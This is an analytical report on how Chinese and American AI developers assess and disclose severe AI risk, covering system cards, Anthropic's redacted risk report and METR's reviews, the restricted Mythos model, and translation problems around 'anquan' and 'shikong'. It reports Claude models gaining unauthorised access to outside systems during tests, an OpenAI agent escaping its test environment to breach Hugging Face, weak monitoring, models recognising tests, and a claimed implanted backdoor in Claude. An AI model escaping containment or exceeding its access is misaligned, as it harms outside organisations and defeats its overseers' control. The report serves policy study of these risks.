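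The commercial explanation isn't complete either, because companies can also make money from open models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, argues that open models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots. Tencent sells cloud services too, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has published the weights of every language model released so far in its Hy series. Alibaba could have done the same, and the differences between the two companies' businesses may be enough to explain why it didn't. A model that Alibaba had planned to publish but held back after seeing the test results would be stronger evidence.

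This ambiguity isn't peculiar to China. American developers also earn money from the closed models that they describe as safer to keep closed.

### What leaders and staff say they fear

Actions like these would be easier to interpret if executives explained them. Zhipu's leaders have been the most forthcoming. Tang Jie, a co-founder, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, will require international cooperation to guarantee safety for "not just one country, but for all the world" (Thorbecke, 1 December 2026).

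A Chinese executive risks little by calling for cooperation. It fits Beijing's language about AI, and a company that depends on foreign goodwill for chips or customers gains from sounding responsible. But Tang chose to talk about self-improvement, which is close to the centre of the argument about losing control, when misuse by criminals would have been a safer topic. His remark is also consistent with the decision of Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, to sign the call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. Zhipu also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it carried out security reviews. Outsiders can put more trust in the two leaders' statements because they were made a year apart and the company also accepted a delay.

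Tencent talks about self-improvement in a very different tone. In August, it announced that Hy4's preview version had helped optimise its own training methods, data strategies and evaluation frameworks, and called this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". In November, it presented the finished Hy4 as moving to the next stage. 智东西 reports that Hy4, working with Tencent's automated research software, Hyra 2.0, raised the training speed of a smaller internal model by 20.1 percent.

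So one Chinese developer advertises something that a founder of another describes as a danger to the world. The two may not disagree much about the facts, though American readers might conclude that Tencent is reckless. Training a small model a fifth faster is useful engineering, but it is far from a system that improves itself beyond anyone's control. Tang may have been thinking of that later stage. Tencent also listed the work of improving models among the areas where Hy4 still trails the best closed models. Still, if Tencent's managers were thinking about the risk, the announcements were a natural place to mention it. The safety section of the November announcement emphasizes cybersecurity and biology, which suggests that those two worry the company more.

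DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, so outsiders have had to rely on what the company's staff say. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a personal blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations efficiently on chips, and expects AI to match or surpass his work within six months to a year. He says he continues because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, and that he has no choice but to join a "cruel arms race".

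Liu dreads a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions. He says Anthropic is the company he least wants in charge, and concludes that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone.

Liu worries a great deal about powerful AI. He fears concentrated power more than misuse, and someone with that fear would see publishing a model's weights as a precaution. An American safety researcher who saw DeepSeek publish its weights might instead infer that people there don't worry about powerful AI. Liu's post doesn't establish that DeepSeek's managers share his view, and he has no evident authority over releases. But it does show that openness is poor evidence of complacency, at least until an outsider knows which danger a developer has in mind.

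### Several disclosures in one season

The Chinese companies behind the autumn's disclosures were all under the same regulatory pressure, so the disclosures should not be counted as separate signs that the companies had become frightened. A company that expects a regulator to ask for safety tests has a reason to start publishing them whether or not it is afraid. Thorbecke points out that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, explicitly added loss of control, and that officials then announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October reports that ByteDance set up a new safety department at about this time.

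Pressure from regulators can make a safety report much weaker evidence of concern, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a company's managers are seriously worried. Without pressure from regulators, perhaps 30 percent of worried companies and 5 percent of unworried ones would publish a safety report, so a report would raise the observer's estimate from 50 to 86 percent. Under strong pressure, perhaps 90 percent of worried companies and 70 percent of unworried ones would publish, so a report would raise the estimate only to 56 percent.

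Tencent's account is a small piece of evidence against this explanation. According to 凤凰网科技, the company says the Hy4 card continued its existing practice of publishing safety evaluations with its models. If so, the practice began before the autumn's pressure, although the outside tests were new.

All these companies faced the same pressure, so the differences in their responses are more informative about each one. Zhipu is the easiest to judge. Its leaders' statements and its release decision are consistent, and an American developer could reasonably think that some of its leaders take loss of control seriously. Moonshot gave up part of a product over cyberattacks, so it probably worries about those, but its views on other severe risks are unknown. Tencent appears to care about cyberattacks and biology and to be fairly unconcerned about models that improve themselves.

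DeepSeek allowed outsiders to publish unwelcome findings and then said nothing about them. This is consistent with serious concern about AI risk, with attention to European regulators, and with a belief that its models are still too weak to do great harm. Alibaba's decision fits its ordinary business so well that it gives outsiders little reason to revise their estimate of how concerned the company is.

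## What can Chinese developers learn from American companies, and how is it received?

A researcher at Moonshot or Zhipu can read far more about how American developers judge severe risk than an American can read about how Moonshot or Zhipu judge it. Deciding how much of it to believe is harder than finding it. Anthropic, for example, publishes long documents about the dangers of its own models and has also called on the US government to slow down Chinese AI.

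### What a reader in Beijing can obtain

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is probably the most useful document for Chinese developers, because it argues for a conclusion about risk rather than only listing test scores. The section on misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be broadly and severely misaligned without anyone having noticed. It also gives reasons this might be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report covers some unreleased models, so Chinese readers can see a little of what worried Anthropic about them.

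Anthropic discloses mistakes too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, highlights a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources with no monitoring or restrictions. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

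Anthropic had reported three of these incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 records of its tests. It found the fourth in August, among records the first search had missed, while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A Chinese developer that runs similar tests can learn where to look for the same fault, and that even a company that wants to disclose its accidents may not know about all of them.

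Outside evaluators are another source of information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit assess the risk of losing control of AI agents inside their companies. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. This helps distant readers, who would otherwise have to guess whether anything important was missing.

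Executives' public appeals are even easier to find, but they are weaker evidence. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) quotes a July post in which Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for urgent action on the risks of human-level AI. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until developers had shared safety standards, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Chinese readers can also see that the leaders of the main American developers have not signed some open letters, including the call for a ban on superintelligence that Zhipu's chief executive signed.

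### What the public versions leave out

The public version of the risk report is redacted. METR's staff have read a fuller version, and it changed their view of the company.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

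A reader in Beijing with only the public report would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. The review corrects the error without giving the examples, so the reader knows roughly which way to adjust but not how far. Anthropic deserves some credit for the correction, because it had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. The review was also late, since METR published its verdict on the July models seven weeks after Anthropic had started selling a newer one, Claude Fable 5.1.

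The public and private versions also differed on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for loss of control because faster progress leaves people less time to notice and correct a dangerous model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

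The two versions hardly differ numerically, but the public one doesn't show how unsure Anthropic was, and uncertainty is part of a risk judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, finding that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

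The nonprofit METR saw a great deal of internal data for its wider study of the speedup, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR publicly reported that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

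Anthropic said that these redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which include Zhipu and DeepSeek. If Anthropic is alarmed by how well its models do AI research, the details that would best convince Zhipu of their ability would also help Zhipu catch up. Anthropic can publish its conclusion and let a trusted outsider vouch for it, but it can't show a rival the evidence without giving up some of its lead.

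American rivals can't see the redacted evidence either, so part of this ignorance would exist even between American companies. Full access wouldn't settle everything. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Chinese readers who assume that the redactions hide a clear Anthropic view would be oversimplifying.

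### A model that most customers could not use

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

This decision cost Anthropic most of the sales it could have made of its strongest model. But the company also gained a lot of publicity from having a model too dangerous to sell, and a sceptic in Beijing could attribute the decision to that. The sceptic would need to explain why others took the claim of danger seriously. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less clear that the model was much better at finding them. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety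 Dialogue?*, a May article in the Geopolitechs newsletter, reports that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency formally asked the operators of critical systems to reassess their defences against AI. Singapore has no obvious interest in promoting an American company's product, although its officials may have relied partly on Anthropic's own account.

Again, Anthropic could show only some of its evidence, because most of the weaknesses Mythos had found were still open to attack and describing them would have helped attackers. According to the Geopolitechs article, the company was handling the model more like a high-risk industrial system, or even sensitive military technology, than like an internet product.

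Some influential Chinese readers accepted that the danger was real. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks. The essay uses Mythos as an example of why managing the risks of advanced AI has become a global problem. It also warns about loss of control, which was not Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos. When the Chinese and American leaders met in May, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* noted that Mythos had helped bring AI safety back onto the agenda between the two governments.

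Other Chinese observers saw the restriction as part of an older American pattern. Geopolitechs describes a view that the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. On this view, once America has a strategic technology, it tries to stop others from getting it, or at least slow them down. Mythos, a powerful hacking model that an American company shares only with chosen partners, looks like a good example. An organisation outside that group could not use Mythos to find its own weaknesses, and had to trust that nobody inside the group would use it to find them.

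These readings are compatible. Mythos could be as dangerous as Anthropic believed, and restricting it could still have given an advantage to the organisations that Anthropic chose. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The launch doesn't show whether Anthropic had restricted Mythos out of worry about hacking or mainly to get attention, since a company with either motive could have gone on to release such a model once it trusted its safeguards or had got the attention it wanted.

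### A call to slow China, published during a summit

On 14 May, while President Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an article by three research assistants at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, gives a Chinese account of it. According to the article, Anthropic argued that advanced chips were still essential for training frontier models, and warned that Chinese developers could narrow the American lead to a few months by exploiting gaps in export controls, using computing power abroad and training their models on the output of American ones, a technique known as distillation.

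The Fudan researchers discuss this text in their section on chips, together with American politicians who want tighter controls, and a caption describes it as a call for measures to slow China's AI development. They see a "binary logic" of keeping America dominant and China behind in the wider Washington debate. Later in the article, they cite the security concerns about Mythos as a reason for the two governments to talk, because both have an interest in keeping such abilities away from terrorists and criminals. So they treat one of Anthropic's messages as part of the rivalry and the other as news of a shared danger, though the two came within weeks of each other.

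People outside Anthropic would struggle to separate the messages more cleanly than that. If the company's leaders sincerely believe that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, and that they are more careful than their competitors, they will want those competitors to fall behind. A longer lead would also give them time to stop and repair a dangerous model without losing first place. They would therefore support keeping advanced chips from China. If they cared only about market share, they would support the same policy, and they would also have a reason to talk about danger, because the more dangerous AI seems, the stronger the case for denying it to a rival country. People may have both motives and be unable to tell how much each one matters.

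Requests that would burden Anthropic are better evidence than requests that would burden only its competitors. Thorbecke reports that in June the company said slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing", while acknowledging that a pause would be extremely hard to enforce. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. These statements are some evidence, but a Chinese developer might point out that the chip controls would slow Chinese companies whether they agreed or not, whereas Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own.

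Anthropic's treatment of METR is harder for the sceptic to explain. A company that talked about risk only to harm Chinese competitors would have had little reason to let outsiders publish that its own monitoring looked weak, because that finding undermines the idea that American developers can be trusted with technology that Chinese developers can't. The evidence is not conclusive, since Anthropic might want a reputation for openness among American regulators and customers, but it favours the view that people at Anthropic are worried about their own models.

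Chinese suspicion also extends to the American government. Before the talks planned for September, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke infers that officials share this fear, having seen Washington use national security to justify blacklists and export controls. The post isn't a government statement, but Xi Jinping had made a related point in July, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" at the same event where he called for AI to remain under human control.

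Some American officials made the suspicion more plausible. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said during the May summit that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American values and practices into AI and spread them around the world. The Fudan University researchers thought this revealed an ambition to compete over norms. Bessent's remarks alone could lead someone in Beijing to question the purpose of the safety talks, whatever they believed about Anthropic.

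### An American agent and a Chinese model

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's staff investigated using an open-weight model from Zhipu.

The incident actually happened, and it embarrassed OpenAI, so a Chinese reader has less reason to suspect marketing. No company would choose to show how seriously it takes AI risk by letting an agent loose on another company's systems. The incident is good evidence that loss of control is a real risk, but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI's managers had judged that risk beforehand. They may have thought such an escape very unlikely, or thought it possible and accepted the risk to run the test.

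OpenAI's account of the incident may have made its later assurances less persuasive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) complain that OpenAI did not admit even part of what had happened until the end of July, and that the public learned in August that the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied. All three campaign against building superhuman AI, so they are not neutral. But Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also said that he sometimes wondered what would have happened if his company had not disclosed the attack. A Chinese developer might conclude that it can learn more about American accidents from the victims than from the companies responsible.

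Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, drew a friendlier lesson. She wrote that the Chinese model had helped to contain the incident, and she thought this showed both how capable autonomous agents had become and how much countries needed to cooperate when one failed unexpectedly. She could have used the episode to criticize American developers, since an American company had caused it. Chinese developers can also cite it to Americans who treat open weights only as a danger, because defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines without its developer's permission.

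The incident weakens one assumption behind the case for slowing China, that the leading developers are also the best able to control what they build. It doesn't show that Zhipu's model was safer than OpenAI's, because a tool that helps an investigator can also help an intruder.

### The "backdoor" finding on Claude

Chinese distrust also extends to the models themselves. Xiao reports that the China National Vulnerability Database identified what it described as a backdoor vulnerability, or hidden way into a system, in Claude, and that Alibaba then prohibited its staff from using Claude internally. The Chinese translation of Xiao's article calls the backdoor "implanted", which suggests that somebody put it there on purpose and that it was not an accidental flaw.

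Xiao attributes the description to the database and doesn't endorse it. She presents the episode and American security reviews of Chinese AI products as two halves of a pattern, and worries that the two governments will keep responding to each other's restrictions.

We can't infer much from Alibaba's ban about what its managers think of Anthropic. A large Chinese company would find it awkward to keep using a foreign product after a national database had listed it as compromised, whatever its engineers thought of the evidence. Alibaba also makes models that compete with Claude, so the ban may not have hurt it much. But the ban does remove a source of information, because people who use a rival's model every day learn which requests it refuses and how it behaves when a task goes wrong, and they can compare this with what the developer has published. The database's finding may also make Anthropic's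 documents harder to use inside a Chinese company, because a manager who wanted to copy one of Anthropic's safety tests could be asked why the source should be trusted.

### Chinese experts who take the warnings seriously

Many Chinese experts nevertheless think that the Americans who warn about AI are sincere. The Geopolitechs article, written by a participant in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts (known as Track II dialogue), describes the American participants as very serious researchers. They discussed whether models might learn to deceive people or act beyond their permissions. They also argued that a catastrophe that began in the United States would quickly reach China, which would be an odd point to stress if they only wanted to hold China back.

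This is direct testimony about sincerity, but it concerns experts who attend dialogues. They may be more worried and less concerned with profit than the executives who approve releases. The writer also enjoys the talks and wants them to continue.

Other Chinese experts have said more about the danger than about the motives of the Americans who warn of it. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, criticised Washington's language of "winning the AI race" and treated AI safety as a real common interest. Fu (2025), a former vice foreign minister, made a similar case after the Paris summit in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, but also complained that some countries were trying to shut down platforms for cooperation.

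Articles in English might be aimed at foreigners, so it is useful to check them against what Chinese readers see at home. Just before the May summit, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, named the growing risks of AI as a challenge shared by China and the United States. In July it ran an interview in which Xue Lan, a prominent scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua, discussed those risks and China's responsibility for dealing with them, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. The party's newspaper probably wouldn't promote the subject if Chinese officials regarded all of it as an American trick.

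Chinese experts can accept the danger and still reject American leadership in dealing with it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan, whose views AI Safety in China summarises, wants the two countries to exchange safety incident reports and methods for testing models, but says China would not accept risk rules that the United States had defined alone. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts ask why a country without a basic federal AI law presents itself as the leader on safety, and why, if it is so worried, it doesn't restrain its own companies first. Someone who fully believes Anthropic's risk report could still fairly ask both questions.

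Some of the Chinese audience had other priorities. In May, according to Geopolitechs, policymakers and people in the industry were still thinking mainly about chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. That has been changing. Thorbecke, drawing on Concordia AI's annual report, writes that official concern has moved from what AI systems can say towards what they can do, and that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

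Nearly all of this evidence comes from scholars, officials and journalists, and developers may see things differently. Xiao notes that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu's Tang Jie have both spoken recently about human-level AI and the need for safety evaluation, but they could have reached that view by watching their own models. Product changes might be better evidence. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and Tencent limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4. One would expect both decisions from companies that took the Mythos warning seriously, but pressure from Chinese regulators could also have led to them.

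## What is lost between Chinese and English?

Chinese and American developers mostly discuss risk in their own languages. The most important Chinese word on the subject, 安全 (anquan), can be translated as "safety" or "security", which suggest different fears in English.

### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) loses some of its meaning in English. Chinese policy documents on AI often use it in phrases such as 确保技术演进安全、可靠、可控, or "ensure that the technology's evolution is *anquan*, reliable and controllable".

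A translator can render *anquan* as "safe" or "secure", and the choice changes what the author seems to be worried about. If the translator writes "safe", the author seems worried that the technology might hurt people, and "controllable" suggests that its operators can correct or stop it. If the translator writes "secure", the author seems worried about hackers and hostile governments, and "controllable" suggests that China, rather than a foreign supplier, is in charge of the technology.

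Both translations are correct, so the reader has to look at the context. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, notes that senior party leaders had used a nearly identical phrase for years and seemed to mean national security and sovereign control over AI. The wording above comes from version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a later document quoted in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The sentence goes on to call for preventing a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival, so "safe" is the better choice. An American who had learned from the older speeches that the phrase was about national security and control would have missed this.

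A sentence's position can also help show what it means. In July 2024, the party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan points out that the call came after items on food, drugs and biosafety, while AI-generated content was in a different section. He concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though it wasn't clear which ones. The official English version has "oversight systems" where Sheehan's more literal one has "supervision and regulation". A foreigner who relied on the official version could therefore have underestimated the chance of new rules.

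Titles are harder because they have little context. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). TC260 is the committee that writes China's information-security standards. The translation renders *anquan* as "safety" in the document's title and "security" in the committee's full name.

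CSET describes the version that followed as naming more than 30 "safety risks", from biased algorithms and leaked personal data to answers about China's political system, whereas an American developer might expect a document with that title to be mainly about weapons or deception. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, reports that the 2025 national standard requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. A Chinese company that says its model has passed *anquan* tests may therefore mainly mean that the chatbot gives approved answers about Taiwan.

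In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made *anquan* promises, which the English version calls commitments on "AI safety and security". Specialists disagree about whether these resemble the Seoul commitments. Singer reads them as close to the Seoul commitments, as do Elmgren and colleagues, but the China Media Project calls this convergence imagined. It notes that ten of the 17 companies contributed to the 2025 standard, and infers that the pledge puts political security first. It also disputes a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

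The word alone can't settle this argument. The commitments put reliability tests first, and those have little to do with either censorship or catastrophe. Helping to write a standard also doesn't show what a company fears, because its chatbot must meet that standard before it can legally launch in China. Clark could easily be right about many Chinese scientists but wrong about some of these companies.

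Translation into Chinese can also lose the distinction between "safety" and "security". The obvious Chinese translation is the same for "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute", the old and new names of the British institute renamed in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus.

English usage isn't settled either. The Center for AI Policy associates "security" with adversaries, whereas Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts misuse under "safety" and uses "security" mainly for attacks on the AI system. A terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen would therefore be a security problem by the Center's definition and a safety problem by Concordia's.

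### Loss of control, alignment and AGI

The Chinese word *shikong* (失控) has an obvious English equivalent, "loss of control", but Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for security and strategy, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. It proposed that the word mean that a system fails to operate according to human-intended objectives, or that people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The American *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (Brookings, 2024) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.

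The first half of the Chinese definition would cover a faulty system that anyone could switch off. The Chinese glossary also lists a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, in which terrorists use a model to learn how to make weapons. American developers would call that misuse. If a Chinese company reported that it had tested for *shikong* ("loss of control"), an American might think it had checked whether the model resists being shut down, when it had actually checked whether the model explains how to make nerve agents.

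The Tsinghua glossary also shows that version 2.0 of the governance framework already covered loss of control, describing AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. Version 3.0 may have given the danger more prominence, but Chinese official documents covered it by December 2025 at the latest.

The two glossaries came out of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua have run since 2019, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The participants wanted each side to know exactly what the other meant, so they wrote parallel definitions rather than trying to agree on common ones. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua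 CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its list that March and one more in January 2026, which is slow compared with how fast the models change.

The exercise has also shown that the American glossary reserves "catastrophic risk" for far larger disasters than American developers do. The glossary defines it as a risk that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a country's people or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An engineered disease that killed 50 million Americans would not qualify unless it also did that much damage to infrastructure or the environment.

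National security experts wrote both glossaries. Li Qiang, who wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control, directs an institute of military law and suggests borrowing the legal tests for whether a state controls an armed group. Nobody at DeepSeek or OpenAI has to use either glossary. The American one has no entry for safety, security, alignment or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Alignment, the work of preventing misalignment, seems to have more than one meaning in Chinese sources. Concordia AI describes a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark for value alignment that covers Chinese values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness. A model could score well by being courteous and discreet, and still deceive its developers. American companies also use "alignment" to describe training models to be polite. But when CAICT's researchers list "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of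 fast-improving models, they seem to mean something closer to loss of control.

Some Chinese experts avoid American terms on purpose. Dong, writing for Tsinghua CISS, argues that talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling them. If a Chinese researcher doesn't use these terms, it may be because they object to American leadership, regardless of how dangerous they think AI is.

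There is less sign of confusion about the term AGI. In the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying describes AGI as AI that can learn, reason and adapt across fields, which most Americans would accept. Lu disputes the assumption that the state should only support or regulate the companies trying to build it, and better translation would not settle that disagreement.

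### Who reads whom

Chinese specialists clearly read a lot of foreign work. The CAICT report that Ding partly translates in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* cites a German centre's study of how people get around models' safeguards, an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford's AI Index.

The wider Chinese public reads about Western fears too, mostly through summaries. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Coverage of two of them, "AI 2027" and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", probably reached over a million readers. Of the 61 sources, 85 percent presented the arguments neutrally.

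Chinese accounts of the four essays often left out the parts about China. Only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was a central theme of all four. A Chinese financial outlet translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat, and a recruitment firm's version replaced the party with "large state entities". Readers of these versions would get Amodei's warning about AI without much of the hostility that makes other Chinese readers doubt his motives. The originals are freely available in China, so developers who read English can compare them with the translations.

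Nobody seems to have made a similar count of Americans who read Chinese standards, filings, WeChat posts or interviews. The usual claim that very few do is plausible, but the evidence is mostly testimony. *China AI Bulletin*, an English newsletter from Safe AI Forum, says that discussions of international coordination often involve people with an incomplete or outdated picture of Chinese work, though Safe AI Forum has an interest in saying so because its newsletter offers to fix the problem. Ding, who regularly translates Chinese writing on AI, admitted that he had learned a lot from CAICT's summary of recent events. By contrast, the Chinese dialogue participant who writes in Geopolitechs was impressed by how deeply some American experts understood Chinese AI policy.

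American developers also employ many researchers who grew up in China and don't need a translator. These researchers probably have little time or attention for following Chinese regulators, since that isn't their job.

### What machine translation leaves to the reader

Translation used to take weeks. TC260 published its draft requirements on 11 October 2023, and CSET's English version, by a commercial translator and a CSET editor, is dated 8 November. In 2026, anyone can give a Chinese system card to a chatbot and have readable English in minutes. It is unknown how many American safety staff do this, but needing a translation is no longer a good excuse for not reading a Chinese document they know about.

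Machine translators, like human ones, still have to choose between "safety" and "security" when translating *anquan*. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, lists "AI application security classification", "agent safety" and "AI safety guardrails" among TC260's priorities for 2026. The Chinese almost certainly uses *anquan* in all three. A good model can flag each ambiguous case if asked, but only readers who already know about the problem will ask.

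Some documents are unavailable to translate. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) reports that China's standards body has become less open and often delays publication. CSET also considers it unclear how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models, which even a perfect translation of the standards can't show.

Readers also have to know how influential an author is. Sheehan writes that senior academics often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where technology executives dominate the debate. In 2021, for example, Gao Wen co-wrote a paper warning that an AI able to improve itself would cause a catastrophe by default. The argument was familiar, but Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the party's Politburo. Someone who read only the translated paper would have had no reason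 to treat it as more than another academic warning.

A chatbot with web access could find that detail about Gao. It would have more trouble judging how much the views of such people matter, because specialists disagree. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* treats the comments of leading scientists as clues to where Chinese policy and technology are going. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, thinks China's frontier-risk community has far less authority than its security and industrial bureaucracies. Lee's main evidence is an essay on AI risk by the minister of state security, which begins with fake videos and "public-opinion warfare". The scientists and the minister may both be poor guides to what Moonshot's managers believe.

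### Who chooses what English readers see

Most Americans who follow Chinese work on AI safety rely on a few intermediaries to select, translate and explain it. Concordia AI is probably the most important of them. For its 2024 report, Concordia collected papers on frontier AI safety with substantial Chinese authorship. It included work on large models and on AI for scientific research, and excluded military AI and most work on protecting models from theft or attack. To identify the main research groups, it looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guide the work, and counted a group if at least one of its researchers had guided three papers.

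It found 11 key groups and nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. The July 2026 edition counted 28 groups and, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), 57 papers in April 2026. One month's total isn't directly comparable with a six-month average, but the growth is too large to be an accident of timing.

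The figures are less useful for judging what developers believe. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, so at most eight are at companies or state-backed laboratories. Sheehan noted in 2024 that China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety work. An American could see the count rise every year and learn nothing new about the views of the people who approve releases at DeepSeek.

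Concordia AI's newsletter, which came out every two or three weeks in the autumn of 2026, covers the companies more closely, including Moonshot and ByteDance. But Concordia AI deals with both DeepSeek and OpenAI, so it has reasons to stay welcome in both countries. Its unflattering findings about DeepSeek's model suggest that payment doesn't stop it from publishing criticism. China has few independent alternatives. The writer Nick Corvino, cited in EconoTimes, argues that Chinese safety researchers outside established institutions have almost no funding, while commercial testers depend on customers.

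Readers of Ding's *ChinAI* newsletter vote on what he translates, and those who can afford it pay voluntarily so that everyone else can read it free. In one vote they chose the CAICT report over Ding's preference, an article about people who resist AI. He translated half of the report at first and asked for volunteers to help with the full version. Voting keeps the newsletter useful to its readers, but people rarely vote for a subject they haven't heard of.

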